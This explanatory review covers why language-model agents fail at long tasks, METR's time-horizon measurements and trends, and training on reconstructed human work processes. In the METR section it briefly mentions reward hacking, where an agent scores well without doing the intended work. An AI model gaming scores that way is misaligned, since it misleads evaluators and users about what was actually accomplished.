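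The same arithmetic also gives a reason for optimism. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula behind the last column, H = ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step and H is the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to half. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it multiplies H by about ten. Ordinary improvements in accuracy could therefore let models complete much longer tasks without any new method for teaching them to recover from mistakes.

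The steps of real tasks are neither independent nor equally hard, which can greatly change the expected success rate on long tasks. Suppose an agent is 99.9% reliable per step on half of its tasks and 98.1% reliable on the other half. Its average is 99%, but it completes about 18% of 1,000-step tasks, nearly all from the easier half. With a constant failure rate of 1% per step, it would complete almost none. Some models of how success falls with task length also assume a constant failure rate.

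### How a model's own errors affect its later steps

Steps may also depend on each other because a model reads its earlier output before it writes the next part. Sinha and colleagues designed a task to isolate this effect. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If "chair" is worth 40 and "river" is worth −15, a model given "chair" and then "river" should answer 40 and then 25. The model gets all the knowledge it needs from the dictionary and the plan from the words, so it only has to carry out the plan.

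They tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. If it had been 99% reliable on every turn, more than half of its runs would still have been free of mistakes after 68 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. The models could do the lookups and the additions separately with near-perfect accuracy over many turns, so the difficulty lay in combining them while keeping track of the total.

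Accuracy on individual turns also fell as a run went on. The cause could have been the longer context or the growing number of mistakes in it. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The smaller models did worse than at the start even with an error-free history, so length mattered, but accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but less accurate after one with errors.

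Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from next-token training. A model that has learned to continue a document in the most likely way may continue a document full of mistakes with more mistakes. This fits the argument about the process missing from web text. But the experiment varied the models' context, not their training data, so it cannot show that training on more records of recovery from mistakes would have prevented the effect. It also shows that models can fail at long tasks even when someone else has done all the planning.

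Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 however many errors the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards right answers rather than likely continuations. Another is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models worked out each new turn without referring to their old answers. Asking models without this training to write out their steps did not stop earlier errors from reducing accuracy. Asking them to check their earlier totals had mixed results, partly because the checks used up the context and contained errors.

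Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once, DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six without reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, handled over 100. GPT-5 handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Keeping a running total is very different from working on a software project, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic tests of agents. They judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, which asks agents to research questions, 33% on WebShop, which has them shop online, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. These are rough estimates, because an agent that repeats an unsuccessful search may be copying its past behaviour or may be unable to generate a better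 approach.

### Evidence from later experiments

Several studies from 2026 support the finding that errors make further errors more likely. In the reasoning traces in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models lost track of the state of a problem on 8.9% of the steps that followed an error and 3.1% of those that followed a correct step. Errors could also cluster this way because some parts of a problem are harder than others. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) rules out this explanation by changing how many of a model's earlier answers were correct, which affected its later accuracy. Longer answers also reduced accuracy, separately from the effect of earlier errors.

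Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found that some parts of a task are much more fragile than others. Qwen3-8B processed 400 records one at a time without reasoning, and had to include a running count in every answer. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. But when Serval added 10 to a single count in the history, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. If each later message began with a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps. In a real project, carrying an old error forward like this could be just as bad as making new ones.

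Experimenters usually insert the errors themselves, which may exaggerate the effect. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) compares inserted mistakes with mistakes the model was likely to make anyway. The model was less likely to repeat the second kind if the failed move stayed in the record than if it was deleted, although it still repeated many. The base model clearly tended to copy moves from its context. Preference tuning, a later stage that trains a model towards the better of two answers, removed most of that tendency.

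A record of errors is also more useful when the errors have changed something outside the text. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took over planning tasks in which an earlier agent had saved a wrong value. They got 66% of the next few values right when a note identified the error and gave the right value, compared with 51% when the note was empty. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history as though the agent had saved the right value, but left the wrong one in the plan. The models then got 44% right, compared with 50% with the original history. Hiding past errors helps when a model only needs to avoid imitating them, but an agent may need to know about them to correct them.

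*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested whether a long chain of dependent steps must break down. In the test, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, had to calculate a cryptographic code called an MD5 hash through 196 tool calls, copying four large numbers correctly from each stage to the next. If each call were 99% reliable, 14% of runs would succeed. The model got 21 of 34 completed runs right, or 62%, which corresponds to about 99.8% reliability per call. But another 71 runs stopped early, got stuck in loops or were abandoned during development. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 20%.

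Success in this task collapsed when the model's earlier reasoning was removed from its context. Qwen3 had managed the running totals without its earlier reasoning, but models do not always do better with less of their past in context. *LEAD* (2026) reports a compromise for long puzzles, in which the model handles steps separately but keeps enough nearby context to correct errors.

The strongest recent models still do worse as the number of stages rises. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models, including Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event sets off the next. At 13 stages on one set of tasks, Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra on its own both scored about a fifth of what they scored on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra held up much better inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's software for coding agents, so the tools around a model evidently affect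 how long a task it can handle. It is unclear from these scores whether the models did worse because they were reacting to their own errors or because they had more chances to make one.

### Errors with and without a warning

An agent with tools is less like a learner that has only finished text to copy. When it runs a faulty program, the computer prints an error message, so the agent does not have to notice the fault unaided. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents that use workplace software, reports how often agents recovered from different kinds of mistakes. They recovered from 54.8% of errors in running commands when they had the documentation, but never recovered when they had failed to attempt part of the task, which produces no error message. Similarly, in *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game for agents, most agents eventually got past explicit errors, sometimes after repeated attempts,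 but did poorly at preparing for later stages when nothing prompted them.

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) studied errors that give no warning, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line and getting a message that the change had succeeded. They stopped agents just after 129 such errors and had other models take over. Without help, the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21% of the errors it faced. In 16% of cases, it also finished the task and told the user, if there was one, about the error. With instructions for the repair, these figures rose to 43% and 27%. At least 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to fix, so the rates understate how well the models did on the rest.

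Noticing errors was only part of the models' difficulty. Across twelve models, Dokme and colleagues counted 28 corrections in 1,437 attempts without help. Telling the models that an earlier action had been wrong raised the count to 33, and telling them which action made no further difference. Telling them how to repair the error raised it to 151. Most of the models were fairly small, but the pattern is what one would expect from models that have seen many descriptions of errors and few examples of people undoing them.

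Many unrepaired errors do not matter for the task. In the attempts that Duan and colleagues studied, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, but also 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. The pⁿ calculation treats every error as fatal, so it underestimates success in such cases. An automatic score can also overstate success. In *SecondChance*, 40 of the 84 attempts scored as successful in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, left the original error in place, and in some of them a duplicate payment had still gone through.

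## How task length is measured and how fast it has grown

If errors add up over a task, an agent should succeed less often as tasks get longer, and researchers can measure the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published such measurements since March 2025. These measurements are the most direct test of the claim that models stall on tasks longer than an exam.

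### Tasks, people and agents

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, started with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours, and the last seven are research engineering problems of about eight hours each. The longer tasks include looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia (one minute for a person), finding a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes), writing a script to convert data from one format to another (56 minutes), and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster (eight hours).

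METR counts a task as long only if people could not easily split it up, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes typical work lasting several hours as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. This is very close to the work that Newman expected to be hard for models. But METR's tasks also resemble exams, because the instructions contain what the worker needs and a program scores the result.

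To measure how long each task takes, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and asked them to work as quickly as possible. The original study used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, so if one expert needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4). When METR had too few usable times, it used an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this was the case for 29% of the tasks in METR's later, larger collection.

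METR timed people who had never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. A person who knows the code well might finish it much faster. On a small set of changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

METR then connects a model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it as an agent, and normally has it attempt each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing the work as intended. METR does not count the time the agent takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours.

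The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the human time in minutes, p is the model's chance of success, α reflects how capable the model is, and β sets how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, and each doubling of t multiplies the odds by e^(−β). The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the odds are even, and the 80% horizon is the time at which they are four to one.

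### GPT-5 on a ten-hour task

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) compares these figures with a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes for the earlier model o3. The two GPT-5 figures are enough to recover the whole curve of success rate against task length. Going from 25 minutes to 137 is 2.45 doublings, and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so each doubling multiplies the odds by about 0.57.

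A ten-hour task takes 600 minutes, which is 2.13 doublings beyond 137 minutes. The odds of success are therefore 0.57 to the power 2.13, or 0.30, and the chance of success is 0.30/1.30, or about 23%. A model with a horizon of little more than two hours should finish nearly a quarter of the ten-hour tasks in METR's collection, if the curve is still accurate at that length.

The 80% horizon comes from a fitted curve rather than an independent measurement. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately, and a model's 80% horizon may fall when the model gets better at the hard ones. METR (2026) explained this in a January note on the method's limitations.

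### From two seconds to a working week

The earliest model in the series, GPT-2 from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The table gives the main later estimates.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Revisions and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Rests on single-step tasks |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | In the range where human time predicts difficulty poorly |
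| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | early 2025 | just under an hour | 80% horizon of 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 80% horizon of 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | about 5 hours | First published as 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | First published as 14.5 hours; 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | Beyond what the tasks could measure reliably |
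| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | Measured with added, longer tasks |

Recent estimates are much less certain than early ones. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But people had completed timed attempts at only five of those 31, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In March METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a setting that stops a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and brought Opus 4.6 down from 14.5 hours to about 12.

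The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom, mainly because the test had few tasks the model could not do. The raw results are easier to interpret. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) counts 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. These results are good evidence that the model could do some tasks longer than eight hours, but they don't help much to determine whether its horizon was 8 hours or 40.

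By May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, the chart carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

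A doubling time of 3.6 months means that task length grows about tenfold a year. The original study found a doubling time of seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of about 210 days over the whole earlier period, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure, 3.6 months, is about 110 days. Reinforcement learning is a likely reason for the faster growth, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that the speed-ups it found were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

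Even forecasters who knew the series well underestimated its growth. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, a working week. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated growth at tenfold a year but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November. Kwa and colleagues themselves projected that models would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. The horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, and at the current pace two more doublings would bring it to about a month of work around the middle of 2027.

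### A constant chance of failing

The logistic curve describes the results without explaining them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested an explanation, that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, however far into the task it is. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. This is the pⁿ calculation for independent steps, with minutes in place of steps. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's, which answers a natural question about horizons, namely why a model that can do one day's work can't simply do it twice.

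Ord's curve has only one parameter and fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's curve did. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can mean failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. If that were right, it would support the idea that models have learned too little about fixing mistakes.

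Under Ord's formula, which assumes a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. GPT-5 fits less well. Its 80% horizon should be 44 minutes, but METR's curve gives 25. For the ten-hour task, the formula gives a success rate of about 5%, while METR's curve gives 23%. GPT-5 therefore did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant failure rate would imply.

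This pattern could arise if tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. If GPT-5 had a half-life of 35 minutes on half of the tasks and 22 hours on the other half, its success rates would almost exactly match the ones METR published, 80% at 25 minutes and 50% at 137 minutes. At ten hours it would still complete more than a third of tasks, nearly all from the easier half, even though its failure rate stays constant within each task. Ord warned in a footnote that mixing tasks like this would produce a longer tail.

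METR's repeated runs show that tasks do differ this much. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on each task, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of them (2 × 0.5⁶). Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. One AI's runs on one task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if every run were independent and METR's type of curve were correct. A 50% horizon is therefore a better measure of how many tasks of that length a model can do than of its chance of succeeding on a given one.

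It is also possible that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026) tested for this with the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to describe how parts wear out. In terms of the 50% horizon it can be written

p = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant failure rate, and a κ below 1 means the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated a κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. The estimate for people was about 0.37. Larger models failed less often overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the constant rate as a default assumption.

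A κ of 0.67 reproduces both of GPT-5's published horizons. The table compares what the three curves then give for other lengths.

| Human time | METR's logistic curve | Constant failure rate | Weibull, κ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 23% | 5% | 16% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 0.0005% | 1% |

We cannot tell from the data which curve is right at the bottom of the table. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull and logistic curves each fitted better for seven models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which used a different set of problems from a mathematics and programming site, also found that exponential and logistic curves ranked the models in much the same way. It advises reading horizons as summaries of one benchmark rather than measurements of a mechanism.

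A κ below 1 does not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. These analyses use only the final result of each attempt and the task's human time, not when the agent went wrong. A falling failure rate could come from agents that recover well from errors or from the mix of easy and hard tasks. The same doubt applies to the human figure, because it pools people of different ability. If people's success rates do fall more slowly than models' as tasks get longer, poor recovery in models could be part of the reason, but tests that track errors directly are much better evidence for that.

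### Whether difficulty rises where familiar text ends

If the argument from missing records is right, extra length should matter little while tasks still resemble web text, but tasks should get harder quickly as they get longer once they no longer do. METR's curve can't show such a change, because it assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. They gave each of the 228 tasks its own difficulty, θ, estimated from which AIs had solved it, and related this to the task's human time:

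log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βθ, with θ = f(log₂ t) + a deviation for the task

The deviation allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty, and f can be any smooth curve that never falls. If f were a straight line, average difficulty would rise as METR assumes. The team fitted the curves on four fifths of the task families at a time and tested them on the rest. The new curves were more accurate than a METR-style curve on all 12 measures, though the differences were small.

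The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A model that moves from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than one that moves from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both moves look the same on METR's chart. At first sight, this fits the argument that tasks of up to half an hour are familiar to models and longer ones get harder.

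The details fit the argument less well. Difficulty also climbs between a few seconds and two minutes, where the tasks should be the most familiar. Many exam problems take longer than half an hour, so that is early for exam-like text to run out. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily up to the longest tasks, with no sign of an extra barrier at around a day, where the argument implies there should be one.

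The flat stretch may also have more ordinary explanations. METR's single-step tasks end at 30 seconds and its agent tasks start at about a minute, so the early climb may partly reflect the switch from answering a question to working with tools. Kwa and colleagues describe a ten-minute task as about the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, and a one-hour task as the smallest that could be a worthwhile project by itself. Difficulty may start to climb at 30 minutes because tasks begin to combine several steps that depend on each other, which would make them harder even for a model that had read perfect records of such work. Human times for the shorter tasks may also include a lot of reading and looking things up, which takes a model little time.

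This analysis uses one curve for all the AIs, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview. If gaps in the training text caused the bend, it should move as developers add records of agents at work, but a shared curve can't show whether it moved. The gain in accuracy came mostly from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era, so the bend may describe those models better than today's.

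Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length are more promising to study. Nguyen and Fithian note that a better predictor may exist where difficulty varies widely but human time does not predict it. Familiarity could be that predictor, and researchers could come close to a fair test of the argument by rating how well the web documents each of METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian used only human time and groups of similar tasks, so their results do not show whether familiarity predicts difficulty.

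They also caution that the trend may not hold for longer tasks. Their data end at about 30 hours, and difficulty may not rise at the same rate from a day to a week. The November estimates depend on this part of the range.

### Uncertain human times

METR's time horizons depend on how long people take to complete the tasks, and METR treats those times as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with uncertainty in the times included, which made the intervals around the horizons 14% wider. A consistent error in the times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

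Averaging only the successful human attempts also makes tasks look shorter than they are if slower workers are more likely to fail or give up. In the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at tasks from the two collections of longer problems. Taking the failures into account raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. If the true horizons of two models were 4.6 and 9.2 hours rather than 2 and 4, the second would still be one doubling ahead. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models can handle tasks of a given length by about four months.

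METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, those tasks would look too short, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, raises a more serious objection to the 80% horizons. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and Moss argues that accounting for this cuts the length of task that models can complete at 80% reliability by roughly a factor of ten. That correction is probably too large, because Nguyen and Fithian also accounted for this variation, and their curves for the strongest models nearly match the METR-style ones. Moss finds that even a tenfold correction would shift forecasts by no more than about a year.

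### Growth past exam length

Between March 2025 and November 2026, the longest 50% horizon rose roughly fortyfold, from just under an hour to about a working week. These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even half a working week is much longer than an exam.

This is strong evidence against the strong conclusion, which says that long tasks stay out of reach until someone finds a new method. If it were true, growth should have slowed as horizons approached a day, but it sped up. For self-contained software tasks that a program can score, the strong conclusion is false, unless reinforcement learning on language models counts as the new method. There is some reason to count it, because every model with a horizon above an hour came out after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Before o1, horizons were no longer than an exam. METR's chart therefore can't show how far models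 would have got on web text alone.

Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. In its 2025 post announcing the study, METR also observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. Newman would have expected both observations. Models were weak at the parts of work that finished products leave out, and they completed longer tasks as they got better at those parts.

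The weak conclusion, that models learn long tasks later and at greater cost, still holds. Every model does worse on longer tasks, and the longest time horizon of any model passed one hour in April 2025, with o3, and eight hours about ten months later, in February 2026, with Opus 4.6. But models would also master short tasks first if longer tasks simply gave them more chances to fail, so the delay is poor evidence that missing records are the cause.

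Software is also the field with the most process records on the web and the one where computers can most easily score a model's attempts. Rapid growth in software is compatible with much slower progress on work that people seldom write down. Critics such as Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argue that horizons inside AI companies are already far shorter than METR's trend implies. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential growth in other domains but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If missing records explain much of that range, the kinds of work with the fewest records should have the shortest horizons, even after allowing for how easily a program can check the results.

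## Recovering and recording how people work

If models do badly at long tasks because web text leaves out how people did the work, training them on that process should help. Researchers have tried to obtain it in two ways. One is to use software to reconstruct how someone might have made a finished product. This takes little effort and can draw on the whole web, but nobody can check the reconstruction against what actually happened. The other is to record people as they work. A recording shows what they did, but people have to agree to be recorded, and it leaves out whatever they only thought.

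### Inferring the thoughts behind a text

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat web text as the compressed result of a longer process of thinking. They write X for the text and Z for the thoughts behind it. Together these have the joint probability

p(Z, X) = p(Z) × p(X | Z)

where p(Z) is the probability of having these thoughts and p(X | Z) is the probability of writing this text after having them. Ordinary pretraining fits only p(X), the sum of this product over every possible line of thought. A model that trains on Z as well gets practice at thinking before it writes.

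The team had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, invent the missing thoughts:

1. Software cut each page into chunks of about eight sentences.
2. GPT-4o-mini read a chunk and the three before it, then wrote out the background knowledge and reasoning that the chunk left unstated.
3. A coin flip placed each thought before or after its chunk. With the thought first, the model learns to think and then write. With the text first, it learns to infer thoughts from text, a skill the team writes as q(Z | X).
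4. The model trained on the result by ordinary next-token prediction.

Suppose a page about the reminder program contains the sentence "The program now stores every appointment in UTC" (the world's reference time). The thought behind it might be that local clocks jump by an hour twice a year, so a stored local time can be ambiguous.

The team tested the method on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, using 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. Every version trained for up to 8 billion tokens. The table gives scores on MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (school word problems).

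| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The same pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of different pages | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases in four styles | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with added reasoning steps | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Training on pages with inferred thoughts even worked better than training on 17 times as much distinct human text. Extra training does not explain this, because the model given more human text trained on the same number of tokens. The teacher's ability is harder to rule out as an explanation, since GPT-4o-mini is far better at mathematics than the model that learned from it. The paraphrases with reasoning steps control for this, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote them, at a similar total length. Training on them achieved about 70% of the improvement on MATH.

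Ruan and colleagues also separated the thoughts from the chunks they explained and mixed them with unrelated chunks. The model still scored 22.4% on MATH, but only 20.2% on GSM8K. For competition problems, training on a lot of GPT-4o-mini's reasoning apparently mattered more than pairing each thought with its text. For word problems, keeping thought and text together accounted for nearly half of the gain. Recovered thoughts do seem to help beyond the benefit of training on GPT-4o-mini's reasoning, but the headline rise from 5.7% to 25.4% greatly overstates how much.

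### Letting a model improve its own thoughts

A teacher also sets a ceiling, because a developer who wants to build the best model in the world has no better model to learn from. Ruan and colleagues therefore had the model write its own thoughts after a first round of training on GPT-4o-mini's. In each later round, the model proposes four thoughts for every chunk, and the software gives each one a weight:

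w = p(Z) × p(X | Z) / q(Z | X)

It then picks one at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and trains a new model on the chosen thoughts. That model writes the thoughts for the next round.

Dividing by q(Z | X) matters because the model can see the text while it invents the thought, so it could "explain" any sentence by restating it. The table shows how the weights penalize this, using three candidate thoughts for the sentence about UTC. The probabilities are made up, and those of real passages would be far smaller.

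| Candidate thought | p(Z) | p(X given Z) | q(Z given X) | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local clocks jump by an hour twice a year | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.060 | 72% |
| UTC is an international standard | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 24% |
| The program will store appointments in UTC | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.003 | 4% |

The last thought makes the sentence almost certain, but it would be unlikely to occur to anyone who had not already read the sentence. The model proposes it frequently only because it was given the sentence.

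In the main experiment, the team used the same 1.9 billion tokens of web pages in every round and retrained the model from its original state, so only the quality of the thoughts could change. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds, or four when the team also trained each model on practice problems before testing it. The models beat one trained on the plain pages for the same total number of tokens, and choosing among more candidate thoughts, up to eight, helped further.

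This is better evidence than the first experiment, because each round's teacher was the previous round's model. GPT-4o-mini still had an indirect role, since it wrote the examples that started the process. The comparison also leaves out the computation spent on writing four thoughts for every chunk, so it shows that the method gets more out of limited text but doesn't show that it is the most efficient way to improve a model. On GSM8K, scores fell over the rounds, though they stayed above those of models trained on plain text. The decline disappeared after training on practice problems.

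The main weakness for long tasks is that each thought covers only about eight sentences. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss the planning behind a research paper, novel or large program. For example, a thought about one textbook paragraph would not show the author going back to change the outline.

### Rebuilding finished software

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, tried to recover the making of whole software projects. They collected about 300,000 finished projects from GitHub and had Qwen3-30B act out the work of building each one:

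1. A main agent reads the finished project, writes a brief as if a client had requested it, and plans the order in which to create the files.
2. A sub-agent takes each file in turn and plans its contents.
3. The sub-agent opens any other files it needs to know about. The software replaces what the model imagined in them with their real contents.
4. The sub-agent writes its file, and the software substitutes the real code.
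5. A search improves the reasoning. For each step, the model proposes two alternatives, and the search keeps the better one if it makes the real code easier to predict. The search repeats this for three rounds.

The software also gives the model a list of the project's files and a map of how they depend on each other, to keep the invented plan consistent with the real project. The software then joins everything into one long document. During training, the model learns to predict the reasoning and the actions, but not the contents of the files the agents open.

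To test the result, the team continued training Llama-3-8B for 20 billion tokens. They held 88% of the training text fixed and filled the other 12% with either the finished code or the rebuilt process.

| Test | Finished code | Rebuilt process | Rebuilt process after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short functions) | 34.8 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| LongCodeBench, 32,000 tokens | 34.2 | 34.5 | 36.5 |
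| LongCodeBench, 64,000 tokens | 27.4 | 31.1 | 30.3 |
| Ruler (finding facts in 64,000 tokens) | 61.0 | 58.1 | 61.8 |
| GSM8K | 61.9 | 61.9 | 61.0 |
| APTBench (parts of agent work) | 29.0 | 30.1 | 29.7 |

The gains are small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the difference between 34.8% and 37.2% is four problems. A model trained on an existing mix without these projects scored 16.5% on the same test. Adding the finished code therefore raised the score by about 18 points, and turning it into a process added another 2.4. APTBench is the most relevant test because it covers skills like planning a repair or choosing a tool, and scores on it improved by about one point. On its section on open-ended planning for research questions, the score fell from 16.1 to 10.4 after the search.

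The fixed 12% share rules out extra training as the cause. It even puts the rebuilt process at a disadvantage, because the trajectories are about two and a half times as long as the code they lead to, so the model saw fewer projects for the same number of tokens. But the experiment doesn't control for the teacher, Qwen3-30B, which wrote the reasoning and is a newer and stronger model than Llama-3-8B. The comparison text was plain code. A fairer comparison would add the same amount of Qwen's commentary to that code without arranging it as a process.

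The search also lacks the safeguard that Ruan and colleagues built into their weights. It scores reasoning z only by log p(x | z), which measures how well z predicts the code x, so reasoning that spells out the code in advance would score well. The sub-agents' reasoning grew from about 900 tokens to 2,300 during the search. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as deeper reasoning, but some of the added text may only restate the code.

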